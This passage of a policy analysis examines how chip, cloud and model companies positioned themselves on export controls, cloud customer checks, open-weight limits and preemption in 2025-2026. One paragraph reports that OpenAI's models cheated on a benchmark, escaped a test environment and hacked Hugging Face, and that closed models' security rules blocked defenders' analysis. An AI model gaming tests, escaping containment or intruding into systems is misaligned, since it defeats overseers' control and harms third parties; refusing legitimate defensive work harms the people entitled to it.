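When only 45 chips are available, a ban on sales to China lowers the American price from 70 to 55 and gives American buyers 50% more chips. When chips are plentiful, the ban costs the designer a third of its revenue and doesn't help American buyers, because the designer was already charging them its preferred price. In practice, chip designers often let a waiting list build up instead of raising the price enough to match demand to supply. A rule that gives American buyers priority on that list helps them in much the same way as a ban.

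Chips were scarce in 2025. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2025) told Congress that limited capacity for advanced packaging, a late stage of chip manufacturing, could remain a bottleneck through 2028. It also argued that backlogs pushed smaller American buyers to the back of the line.

Some of the bill's most important corporate supporters were large chip buyers. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Microsoft publicly backed the bill, that Amazon's cloud unit privately told Senate staff it did too, and that Anthropic also supported it, according to Ammon News' *Amazon, Microsoft Back Effort to Curb Nvidia's Exports to China*. Nvidia called the bill unnecessary interference in the market, and Meta and Google did not comment, according to The Decoder's *Tech giants push for priority chip access through new export restrictions*. Amazon is formally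 coded as "silent" because it made no public statement, but the report of its private support is better evidence of its position.

Both of Microsoft's positions make commercial sense. The Diffusion Rule limited where it could build data centers, while the GAIN AI Act would have improved its supply of chips at Nvidia's expense. According to investingLive (2025), the bill would also have made it easier for cloud providers to equip their foreign data centers by letting "trusted entities" export chips without a government license.

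Amazon had another reason to back the bill. It designs its own Trainium chips, mainly for use in its own data centers, so a limit on Nvidia's foreign sales would cost its hardware business little.

The main trade association, the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), sided with Nvidia. In a September 2025 letter to congressional leaders, it said the bill was "overly broad" and would complicate export licensing (ITI, 2025). ITI said it wrote on behalf of its 80 member companies, which include Microsoft and Amazon, but two months later the press reported that both supported the bill. Using the letter to code the two companies' stances would therefore have given the wrong result.

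Some of the opponents did not sell chips. A Brookings commentary, for example, argued that the United States would do more for its lead in AI by expanding clean energy and attracting engineers.

Congress left the GAIN AI Act out of the final defense bill that December. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia had lobbied against the act with the White House's support. Also in December, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let the company sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers.

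### Chip location checks and the 2026 defense bill

In 2026, legislators tried to attach three more chip bills to the defense bill. The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line for at least 18 months, and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from companies such as ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. The Chip Security Act would require companies to verify the location of advanced chips they export. It passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee 42 to 0, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank that supports the three bills.

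One way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a coded message from a server at a known location. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be. In optical fiber, a signal covers about 100 kilometers and back in a millisecond. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy of such checks at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is accurate enough to show that a chip sold to a company in Malaysia has moved to Beijing, but not to show which building it is in or to reliably distinguish Singapore from the Malaysian city across the strait.

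ITI opposed the Chip Security Act in its 2025 letter, warning that Chinese manufacturers would advertise their chips as "tracking-free." According to DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, ITI accepted in 2026 that companies might have good commercial reasons to verify their chips' locations themselves, but argued that a government mandate would make foreign customers doubt the privacy of American technology. Mills (2026) reports in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* that the two companies were also lobbying the White House to remove or soften the chip provisions in the defense bill. That report comes from a small news site and is weaker evidence than a signed letter.

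One group of companies outside the four layers supported the Chip Security Act. They specialize in tracking international shipments of sensitive technology (Perlo, 2026, *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*). Their expertise is useful for meeting the bill's tracking requirement, so demand for their services would probably rise if it passed.

In September 2026 ITI sent a letter asking Congress to drop all three bills, and Anthropic left the association over it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Anthropic supported the bills and that ITI's members included Google and OpenAI as well as Nvidia. An ITI spokesperson called the letter the "broad consensus position" of the membership.

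The theory predicts Anthropic's support, but it also predicts that other closed developers will want their Chinese competitors to have fewer chips. Google and OpenAI stayed in ITI. The letter doesn't establish either company's own view, as the GAIN AI Act showed, but neither appears to have defended the bills as Anthropic did. Google now sells chips to outside customers, which gives it a reason to side with Nvidia. OpenAI has less reason to, although its data center plans abroad could suffer if foreign governments came to distrust American chips.

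Cloud providers had more to lose from the 2026 bills than from the 2025 GAIN AI Act. The AI OVERWATCH Act includes language aimed at Chinese companies that rent advanced chips in foreign data centers. Cloud providers would lose customers as a result, so support for the GAIN AI Act does not imply support for the AI OVERWATCH Act.

| Company or association | Diffusion Rule | GAIN AI Act | 2026 chip bills |
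|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Oppose | Oppose | Oppose (press report) |
| Microsoft | Oppose | Support | – |
| Amazon | – | Silent (reported private support) | – |
| Google | – | Silent | – |
| OpenAI | Support if amended | – | – |
| Anthropic | Support | Support | Support |
| ITI | Oppose | Oppose | Oppose |

A dash means the evidence above does not establish a position. Microsoft's stance on the Diffusion Rule counts as "oppose" because the limits it wanted to remove were the rule's central feature.

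The direct cost of the 2026 bills to Nvidia would be modest at first. The company earned $2.4 billion in China in its latest quarter, about 2% of its revenue, all from less advanced chips. It has more at stake in possible future sales. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026. At $25,000 each, for example, those chips would bring in about $22 billion. None had shipped by May, and Nvidia has since stopped H200 shipments to China.

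### The congressional inquiry into Nvidia

The politics changed in late October 2026, when the New York Times reported that American intelligence officials believed a woman close to Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset. She was a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company that had bought large numbers of Nvidia chips and already faced allegations of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Lau and colleagues recount that Huang acknowledged an affair with her, resigned on November 12 and returned 11 days later, after President Trump pressed Nvidia's directors to reinstate him.

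When Huang appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, its chairman, Tim Scott, said senators were concerned about smuggling, intermediaries in third countries and remote access to chips in places such as Singapore and Malaysia (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang conceded that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China but maintained that the company had complied with export controls (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). His concession supports Anthropic's broader claim that smuggling was a real problem, though it doesn't prove the lobster story.

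Nvidia's public position had also shifted. Banks, who wrote the GAIN AI Act, complained at the hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his bill and now claimed to support it. Three days earlier, the company had announced that it would require non-American "neoclouds," newer providers that mainly rent out AI chips, to run Nvidia's tracking software. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, also reported that Nvidia would apply new federal remote-access rules worldwide.

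Nvidia's interests are the same after these moves as before, since it still designs chips and would still earn more if it could sell them everywhere. It made the concessions when Congress was about to impose stricter requirements, and a tool it controls is probably cheaper than one that regulators design. Its position before October is therefore better evidence of what it wanted than the concessions are.

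By December 3, all the lawmakers whose approval was needed had agreed to add the three chip bills to the defense package, but Congress had not yet voted on the package. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass as high as 65%, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

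### Identifying cloud customers

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers and foreign resellers of their services to verify the identity of every foreign customer. Providers would also have to certify their procedures each year and tell the department when a foreign customer rented enough computing power to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

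The proposal's identity checks came from an order that Trump signed in January 2021 to stop foreign hackers from using American servers, and its requirement to report training runs came from President Biden's 2023 order on AI. Trump revoked Biden's order when he returned to office in January 2025, before Commerce had finished the rule, so the reporting requirement, which was the part closest to catastrophic risk regulation, lost its basis. The revocation also weakened one of Anthropic's objections to the customer checks in SB 1047, that they duplicated federal requirements.

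There is some evidence that cloud providers oppose such checks, as the theory predicts. Congress took up a related bill, the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to chips that customers use through the cloud. In a September 2025 letter, ITI warned that the bill could make American companies less competitive and said that, at a minimum, its scope needed to be narrower. ITI acknowledged improvements in one version but never said it would support it, so its position is better coded as "oppose". Because ITI is an association, its letter is only indirect evidence of what Amazon, Google or Microsoft wanted.

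Others wanted to keep customer checks in some form. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, suggested making them a condition of export licenses for companies that rent out enough computing power to train a frontier model (CNAS, 2025).

In November 2026 Commerce adopted a rule that does part of this. The department's export control office said the rule would stop companies from using foreign data centers to get around limits on physical chip sales (BIS 2026). A seller now needs a license if it knows a data center will provide significant computing power to companies based in, or with a parent company in, China or another country under an arms embargo. The threshold is roughly the combined power of 760 Nvidia H100s, far below what a frontier training run needs.

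The rule requires data center operators to find out who owns their customers, but not what those customers are training. It also removed the Diffusion Rule's controls on model weights. Compared with the 2024 proposal, it does more to keep computing power from Chinese companies and less to detect a dangerous model.

The rule also treats cloud providers differently according to nationality. Buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need licenses for advanced chips, but companies with American headquarters are exempt if the seller reports the sale. A Malaysian neocloud therefore needs a license for chips that Microsoft or Amazon can buy without one in the same country. The American companies had faced quotas under the Diffusion Rule in many of the places where they wanted to build.

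Companies have until January 19, 2027, to comment on the new rule, and their comments will be a good test of the theory. If the theory is right, large American cloud providers will try to loosen the limits on Chinese customers but will not oppose the five-country licensing requirement. Nvidia should want to loosen both, if it is willing to say so while Congress is investigating it. Support from the large cloud providers for stricter customer checks would count against the theory, unless independent evidence showed that the checks cost them less than half what they cost competitors.

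### Microsoft's proposal to license data centers

Microsoft had once proposed far more regulation of its own layer. In *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, a policy paper from May 2023, it called for a license for any data center used to test or deploy the most capable models. Operators would need strong cybersecurity, physical security and safety systems, and perhaps proof that they complied with export controls. Microsoft also wanted companies that served these models to verify their customers. The complements model predicts that a cloud provider will resist both licensing and customer checks.

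Raising rivals' costs is a weak explanation for Microsoft's licensing proposal. A license would have burdened smaller providers more, but Microsoft's largest competitors, Amazon and Google, were as well prepared for it as Microsoft. Driving out a few small providers would hardly have made up for creating a licensing authority that could delay every new data center.

A company also risks little by proposing a law that nobody has drafted. Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in the same month, when support for regulation was fashionable. California's SB 1047 soon included customer checks much like the ones Microsoft had suggested, but Microsoft took no position on the bill. If it had believed strongly in its own proposal, it could have endorsed those provisions and objected to the rest.

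The licensing proposal is still hard to explain by profit alone. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, has asked for clear federal rules for years. In July 2026 he told Fortune (2026) that the United States had "regulation without transparent or complete rules," and that businesses could not plan under it. Microsoft may have expected governments to intervene eventually and preferred known conditions to sudden orders. That motive is also commercial, but it has little to do with Microsoft's place in the supply chain, and any company that makes large investments could share it.

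### Do the companies simply disagree about China?

Executives at Nvidia and Anthropic say they disagree about how to compete with China, and each side has supporters who don't sell chips.

Critics of export controls argue that Chinese developers who can buy American chips will keep depending on them, whereas a ban will create a market for Chinese manufacturers. In a 2025 letter, ITI cited plans to triple China's production of AI chips as evidence that controls were already having this effect. Brookings, which does not depend on chip sales, warned that the Diffusion Rule would encourage other countries to build systems without American technology. Its criticism of the GAIN AI Act also put it at odds with Microsoft and Amazon, which have both given it money.

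Supporters reply that China is behind and its leaders know it. In Senate testimony in December 2025, Chhabra (2025), who leads Anthropic's national security policy, noted that Xi Jinping had admitted to a shortage of "basic theory and key core technologies." Chhabra worked on technology policy for Biden's National Security Council before joining Anthropic, so these views were not invented for an employer, though Anthropic may have hired Chhabra because the views suited it. Conservative groups such as Heritage Action also supported the three chip bills, despite opposition from the White House, according to Semafor.

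Sincere belief explains Microsoft's positions about as well as profit does. The Diffusion Rule mainly restricted sales to friendly and neutral countries, while the GAIN AI Act restricted sales to China. A company that wanted American technology everywhere except China could oppose the Diffusion Rule and support the GAIN AI Act without considering its own chip supply. Nvidia's record is also consistent with sincere belief, since it has long argued that American chips should become the world standard.

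The details of the GAIN AI Act favor the commercial explanation. An exemption from export licenses was reportedly part of the bill's appeal to Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic, and concern about China gives a cloud provider no particular reason to want one for itself. Amazon also kept its support private, which makes sense for a company that needs Nvidia's chips and doesn't want to offend its supplier. But both details come from press reports, and officials at these companies might give other reasons.

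Anthropic's behavior is harder to explain by profit alone. Like OpenAI and Google, it has an interest in limiting Chinese competitors, but of the three, it was the one that left ITI. It also kept supporting chip controls after Nvidia pledged to invest in it. Its place in the supply chain may explain why it favors the controls, but its willingness to anger a supplier and investor suggests that it also believes in them.

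A better test will come when chips are no longer scarce, because American buyers will then gain nothing from a ban on sales to China. If Microsoft and Amazon backed priority for American buyers because of the shortage, they should lose interest in similar bills, but they should support them just as strongly if their reason was fear of China's progress in AI.

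## Proposed limits on open-weight models

Nvidia and some of its largest customers disagree about chip controls. If complement economics is right, closed developers should support limits on open weights, because they would benefit, and everyone else should oppose them.

Companies gave their views to a federal agency in 2024, when open-weight models were well behind the frontier, and again in an open letter in July 2026, when a Chinese open-weight model had nearly caught up.

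### The 2024 comments to NTIA

In his 2023 order on AI, President Biden told the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, to study the risks and benefits of letting anyone download powerful models. The agency received more than 300 comments (NTIA, 2024). It hadn't proposed a rule, so the comments show what companies thought of limits in general.

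Meta (2024) defended open models, saying that outside researchers find flaws that a developer's own staff would miss, and that closed models create an "illusion of security" because thieves can steal them. It compared limits on open weights to old American controls on encryption exports, which the government largely abandoned. It also argued that other countries would set the standard if American companies could not publish their models.

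However, Meta did not want to release all its models. It had given only a small group of researchers access to Audiobox, an audio model, because people could use it to imitate voices. It also acknowledged that giving models away might not make business sense as training costs rose, so its support for openness depended partly on its business interests, as the theory would suggest.

The table below sorts several comments by the commenter's layer of the supply chain. The positions of Intel, IBM, Databricks and Uber come from *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC*, a selection by the Open Source Initiative, which promotes open-source software and has Microsoft as a sponsor. The selection leaves out Nvidia, Amazon and Anthropic.

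| Layer | Company | Position in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Intel | Favored open development, with security standards |
| Cloud | Microsoft | Voluntary frameworks, with licensing or export limits possible for the most dangerous capabilities |
| Cloud | IBM | Preserve open innovation |
| Models (open-weight) | Meta | Keep restrictions to a minimum |
| Models (open-weight) | Databricks | Allow open weights even at the frontier, and put duties on deployers |
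| Models (closed) | OpenAI | Risk assessments for the costliest models, open or closed |
| Models (closed) | Google | Possible presumption against open release for some future models |
| Applications | Uber | Promote widely available weights |

Microsoft (2024) asked regulators to judge open models by their marginal risk, meaning the danger they add beyond what people can already do with existing tools. It accepted that a model able to help make nuclear or biological weapons might need a license, but said the requirement should not depend on how widely the developer distributed the model.

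Google came closest to the predicted position. It said in its *Response to Request for Comment* (2024) that some future models might be dangerous enough to justify a presumption against releasing their weights. It suggested that before releasing the weights of their most capable models, developers might have to offer them through an API for an extended period without a major safety incident. Such a rule would have required little change from Google, which already sold its best models through an API and whose open Gemma models were lightweight, but Meta would have had to change how it released its most capable models.

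OpenAI (2024) wanted developers to assess the catastrophic risk of any model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, whether they planned to publish the weights or sell access. It proposed no separate limit on open weights, but the same duty would have been harder for open developers to meet. OpenAI said that tests of an open release should cover the ways a malicious user might modify the model, and that such a user could often remove its safeguards. A closed developer can keep its safeguards in place and watch for abuse.

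In July 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA, 2024) recommended that the government monitor the risks of open-weight models but not restrict those then available. Open models were still weak competitors to closed ones. If a firm's place in the supply chain predicts its stance, we would expect closed developers to favor limits more by 2026, when open models competed with theirs more strongly.

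### What prompted the 2026 letter

In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* reported that White House official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of building K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable 5, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions.

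Officials had previously considered several limits on Chinese open-weight models, according to PPC Land's summary of an Axios report. The Commerce Department had thought about putting Chinese AI laboratories on its Entity List, which would have effectively barred Americans from using their models without a license. The White House had considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who worried about stifling innovation stopped these efforts, but some of those officials had since left.

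*Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the renewed proposals aimed to prevent a crippling cyber incident and to preserve the American lead. Only the first aim fits the definition of catastrophic risk regulation.

### What the letter asked for

The letter appeared on July 24, 2026. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) credits Microsoft with organizing it, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang promoted it in his first post on X. Both companies published copies, and Nvidia's, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), includes the 25 original signatures.

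The signatories asked for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, public investment in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and no "premature restrictions on open models." They accepted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks," including modified copies that are hard to trace, but argued that prohibition was the wrong response.

Shepard (2026) observed that the signatories did not mention China or Moonshot. They also did not name a bill or an order, and the word "premature" allows for restrictions later. A signature therefore shows that a company opposed limits at the time, but gives little indication of which future limits it might accept.

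The signatories also defended distillation, in which a developer trains one model to reproduce another's outputs. A company might send a stronger model millions of questions and train its own model on the answers, which costs far less than training an equally good model from scratch. Companies routinely use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models, but a competitor can use it to copy a closed model without access to the weights.

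A broad ban on distillation, like limits on open weights, would help closed developers by making their models harder to imitate. The letter was worded to satisfy both sides. It called distillation a widely used technique and warned against "sweeping restrictions," but said that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" raised legitimate concerns. It did not define "unlawful." Closed developers' terms of service usually forbid customers to train competing models on their models' outputs, so even a company that wanted those terms strictly enforced could accept this passage.

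### The first 25 signatories

| Group | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia |
| Cloud and servers | Microsoft, IBM, Dell Technologies |
| Open-weight models and their distribution | Meta, Mistral, Arcee AI, Black Forest Labs, Reflection, Hugging Face |
| Applications and business software | Box, CrowdStrike, Palantir, Perplexity, Replit, ServiceNow, Telnyx |
| Investors | Andreessen Horowitz, Emergence Capital, Y Combinator |
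| Nonprofits and associations | American Innovators Network, Linux Foundation, Mozilla |
| Other | Arena, which compares AI models; Mariana Minerals, a mining company |

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not signed the letter. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he was "glad to see" the support for open models, and Elon Musk, whose company had not signed either, gave the letter "full support" on X.

Microsoft's role in the campaign strongly supports the theory. Its stake in OpenAI gave it an obvious reason to protect closed developers, but the complements model predicts that its cloud interests would outweigh that stake. Nvidia also led the campaign after pledging to invest in Anthropic.

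Application builders also took the predicted side, more consistently than they had on California's SB 1047. Nearly 200 start-ups made a similar plea to the White House the day before the letter appeared. Michele Catasta, president of Replit, which sells a coding tool built on other companies' models, told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure, which is something we would all welcome."

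Nvidia has a longer-term interest in open models too. Forlini pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to depend less on its chips, partly by designing their own. The many smaller companies that run open-weight models can't afford to design their own chips, so they may become Nvidia's most reliable customers.

### Later signatures

The original split lasted only a weekend. Google and OpenAI had both signed the letter by Monday, July 27, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. PPC Land listed AMD and SpaceX among 77 signatories, and State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026) reported on July 28 that Amazon, which it called Anthropic's largest investor, had signed too. Willison counted 235 signatories on August 2.

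By August 3 there were more than 270 signatories, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They included the chip companies Intel and Groq, cloud providers such as CoreWeave and Lambda, software companies such as SAP, Workday and Zoom, and Siemens. SAP and Siemens had also wanted looser rules in Europe, but the AI Act regulated their own products. A limit on open weights would have affected them mainly as customers, so their decision to sign is a better test of their interests as customers than their position on the AI Act.

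Anthropic is the only one of the four leading American closed developers not on the final list. xAI is not listed under its own name, but SpaceX signed. Musk had announced in May that xAI would dissolve into SpaceX, according to Tesla North's *Elon Musk Merges xAI Into SpaceX to Create New 'SpaceXAI' Brand* (2026). SpaceX's AI business, SpaceXAI, was also a founding member of the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia launched on July 27 to promote open models for security.

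### A test on eleven companies

Fisher's exact test, which is suited to small samples, measures how likely the split would be by chance. The test in the table covers two chip companies, two cloud companies, two application companies, one large open-weight developer and the four closed developers.

| Company | Type | Signed on July 24 | Signed by August 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chips | Yes | Yes |
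| AMD | Chips | No | Yes |
| Microsoft | Cloud | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Cloud | No | Yes |
| Meta | Open-weight developer | Yes | Yes |
| Palantir | Applications | Yes | Yes |
| ServiceNow | Applications | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Closed developer | No | Yes |
| Google | Closed developer | No | Yes |
| xAI | Closed developer | No | Yes, through SpaceX |
| Anthropic | Closed developer | No | No |

At launch, none of the four closed developers had signed, and five of the other seven companies had. There are 462 ways to distribute five signatures among eleven companies, and in 21 of them all five go to the seven companies that the theory predicted would sign. If signing had nothing to do with selling closed models, a result this favorable to the theory would occur about 5% of the time (21/462). A two-sided test, which also counts results at least as unlikely in the opposite direction, gives about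 6% (28/462).

By August 3, OpenAI, Google and all seven of the others had signed. SpaceX's signature should count for xAI after their merger, which leaves Anthropic as the only company missing. The chance that a single missing company would be one of the four closed developers is 4/11, or about 36%, so the final list is very weak evidence that closed developers behaved differently. If xAI is also counted as missing because its own name is not on the list, the chance that both missing companies would be closed developers is 6/55, or about 11%.

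The results also depend on how an analyst classifies xAI. SpaceX has become a large supplier of computing power, with $25.3 billion in contracted revenue from three deals, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Turns to Reflection AI in $6.3B Compute Deal*. Reflection, the customer in one of these deals, publishes open-weight models and was among the first to sign the letter. SpaceX therefore has reasons to support open weights as a cloud provider, but also reasons to fear them as a closed developer.

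| Choice | Probability, July 24 | Probability, August 3 |
|---|---|---|
| xAI is a closed developer and SpaceX's signature counts | 5% | 36% |
| xAI is a closed developer and SpaceX's signature does not count | 5% | 11% |
| Musk's post counts as a signature at launch | 20% | 36% |
| xAI is left out | 8% | 30% |
| SpaceX counts as a cloud provider | 12% | 27% |
| Salesforce and Oracle replace ServiceNow and Palantir | 21% | 79% |

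The last row, which counts SpaceX's signature for xAI, shows how much the choice of companies matters. Salesforce and Oracle are at least as prominent as the companies they replace, but neither ever signed. An analyst who has already seen the list can get a strong or a weak result by choosing different companies.

The test also assumes that the companies decided independently, which is unlikely. Microsoft and Nvidia may have approached their allies first. AMD and Amazon both make chips that compete with Nvidia's, so they may have been missing at launch because nobody asked them or because they did not want to join a rival's campaign. The launch result is still what the theory predicts, but the 5% figure overstates how precise a test based on eleven related companies can be.

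### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded on July 27 in a post on the company's website. He wrote that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that models without dangerous capabilities were a public good.

According to the post, Anthropic's position came from two fears. The greater was that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, would build the most powerful AI and use it for military dominance or repression. A ban on published weights would not prevent this, because such a government could train a model in secret. The other fear was that people would use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models would have serious alignment problems. Open weights could make these dangers worse, but banning American businesses from using them would not help, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate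 US businesses."

Amodei instead asked for:

- tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment for China, with more effort to stop smuggling;
- action against industrial-scale distillation;
- mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

Anthropic's position on a ban is therefore closest to "oppose," which contradicts the prediction for a closed developer. But the three measures could protect the company from open-weight competition. Chip controls and action against distillation would slow the Chinese companies that publish the strongest open models. A testing requirement could keep an open model off the market if its developer could not show that safeguards would survive modification.

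Amodei admitted that a ban would shield American developers but said this had "never been my goal." White House adviser David Sacks had accused leading closed labs of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition." The law firm Mishcon de Reya found it hard to understand how an industry that had been sued over training on pirated books could complain about distillation. This criticism of the industry's consistency is fair, but it does not show that copying a frontier model is safe.

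The Next Web noted another tension. When export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June, the company argued that competing models already offered the capability that prompted the order. Supporters of open weights argue much the same way, that restricting one kind of model does not remove the capability. Amodei also made this point about a ban, so Anthropic was less inconsistent than its refusal to sign might suggest.

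A desire for profit explains what Anthropic proposed better than why it refused to sign the letter. Google and OpenAI also stood to gain from weaker competition, and they signed. Anthropic could have signed too without giving up any of its three measures, because the letter did not oppose testing or chip controls. Instead, it accepted public criticism and what Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) described as growing isolation from the rest of the industry. Anthropic most likely refused because it disagreed with the letter's claims about safety, as Amodei said.

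### Why OpenAI and Google signed

Signing such a vague letter carried almost no risk, so it deserves less weight than a request that could hurt the company making it. Not signing did have drawbacks, as Anthropic discovered. A closed developer that expected no ban, or still hoped for less conspicuous restrictions, could sign mainly to avoid being accused of fearing competition.

Some evidence suggests that companies said different things in public and in private. Lichtenberg (2026) wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had both warned Washington about strong Chinese open models. According to PPC Land's summary of the Axios report, an anonymous source also said that leading AI labs or their allies had proposed a ban to the administration every three to five months. The source did not identify the labs, so the claim can't be used as evidence against any particular company. If one of the signatories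 was among them, its signature would be misleading.

Google and OpenAI have also released the weights of some models, including Google's Gemma and OpenAI's CLIP (which matches images with text) and Whisper (which transcribes speech). Broad limits on open weights could have covered later models of this kind.

Google's cloud business is probably a better explanation for its stance, since a customer that runs an open-weight model there still pays Google. The company also may not have changed its mind since 2024, because it could oppose "premature" restrictions and still believe that some future models should stay closed.

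OpenAI has much less cloud revenue to protect. Forlini suggested that it feared a precedent that would let the government decide which models companies may offer. OpenAI had worked closely with officials before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in June, soon after the withdrawal of Fable 5. A ban on Chinese models might reduce competition, but it could also strengthen officials' claim to authority over American models. Developers of both open and closed models share this commercial motive.

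OpenAI may also have signed the letter partly out of belief. In 2024 it told NTIA that the best American AI ecosystem would include both open weights and paid access, which is consistent with signing the letter two years later. The signature alone does not show how much this belief mattered.

As predicted, almost all the chip, cloud and application companies that took a public position opposed limits. The prediction about closed developers was less accurate. None of the four publicly asked for a ban in 2026, even though the case for one should have been stronger than in 2024, and three signed a letter against restrictions. A general dislike of regulation would explain the final list about as well as complement economics does.

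### Do open weights make AI safer?

The signatories argued that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. An incident that July supported their argument. While trying to cheat on a benchmark, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face. When Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack with commercial closed models, their security rules blocked its requests, so the company ran open models on its own computers instead.

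Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* compared open models to the open-source software that cloud computing and financial services rely on. Nvidia also called for rigorous evaluation, quick repairs and rules against malicious misuse, according to Semafor's *Nvidia launches new security initiative for open-source AI* (2026).

The Hugging Face incident shows that closed models can cause harm and that their restrictions can hinder defenders, but not that publishing weights helps defenders more than attackers. A closed developer could also give verified defenders access that it denies to others. In 2024, OpenAI proposed something similar for operators of critical infrastructure.

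The comparison with open-source software has limits too. When researchers find a flaw in a web server, its users can install a patch that stops attackers from exploiting it on their machines. Open weights also make it easier for researchers to discover that a model will help someone make a weapon, but the developer can't withdraw weights it has already published. Even if it releases a safer version, attackers can keep using the old one.

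Closed access lets a developer monitor its users. OpenAI told NTIA that it and Microsoft had disrupted state-backed hackers who were misusing GPT-4, and that they could not have done so if the hackers had run the model on their own hardware. But this protection fails if someone steals the weights. The letter's signatories also argue that a few closed models that everyone depends on create "single points of failure."

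Amodei's best counterexample was biology. A sufficiently capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, whereas developing and distributing a vaccine takes years even when a government treats it as an emergency. In cybersecurity, defenders can use the same model to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them. The case for open weights is therefore stronger in cybersecurity than in biology, and a single rule based on openness would work badly for one of them.

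The signatories also disagreed with Amodei about the burden of proof. They wanted protections based on "real and demonstrated harms," while he wanted developers to test capable models before release. Waiting for harm makes sense for a weak model, since testing could cost a small developer more than the risk justifies. But if a model might cause mass casualties, those casualties could be the first demonstrated harm, and by then nobody could recall the weights.

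## Federal preemption, the FRONTIER Act and the 2026 calls to slow down

Amodei wanted mandatory safety testing instead of a ban on open-weight models, and either Congress or the states could require that testing. By July 2026 California, New York and Illinois had passed laws on frontier developers, and Congress had passed none. Most large AI companies wanted a federal law to override the state laws but disagreed about what should replace them.

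### The 2025 moratorium on state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The moratorium covered both AI models and applications, such as software that ranks job applicants, and imposed no federal safety duties. The Senate removed it on July 1 by a vote of 99 to 1.

That June, the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging senators to keep the moratorium. Andreessen Horowitz also backed it. OpenAI had asked the White House in March to shield AI companies from state rules in exchange for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. When Congress returned to preemption in December, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said state-by-state regulation would bring the industry to a halt.

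This support fits the theory, but a general dislike of regulation would explain it equally well. Anthropic's opposition is more informative because it contradicts the prediction. Amodei wrote in the New York Times that a ten-year moratorium was "far too blunt an instrument" for such a fast-moving technology, and asked for a federal transparency standard. He later explained that Anthropic had supported disclosure first because detailed rules written too early could have imposed pointless work while missing the main dangers.

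Complying with state transparency laws would have cost Anthropic little, since it already published much of what they required. But the moratorium would have spared it even that cost, so a company that cared only about compliance costs would have backed the moratorium or kept quiet.

### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, tried to combine preemption with federal duties. They released their first attempt, a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, for comment on June 4, 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft ran to 269 pages. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that it would freeze state laws on AI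 development for three years and require twice-yearly audits of the largest developers. House Democrats rejected it within hours.

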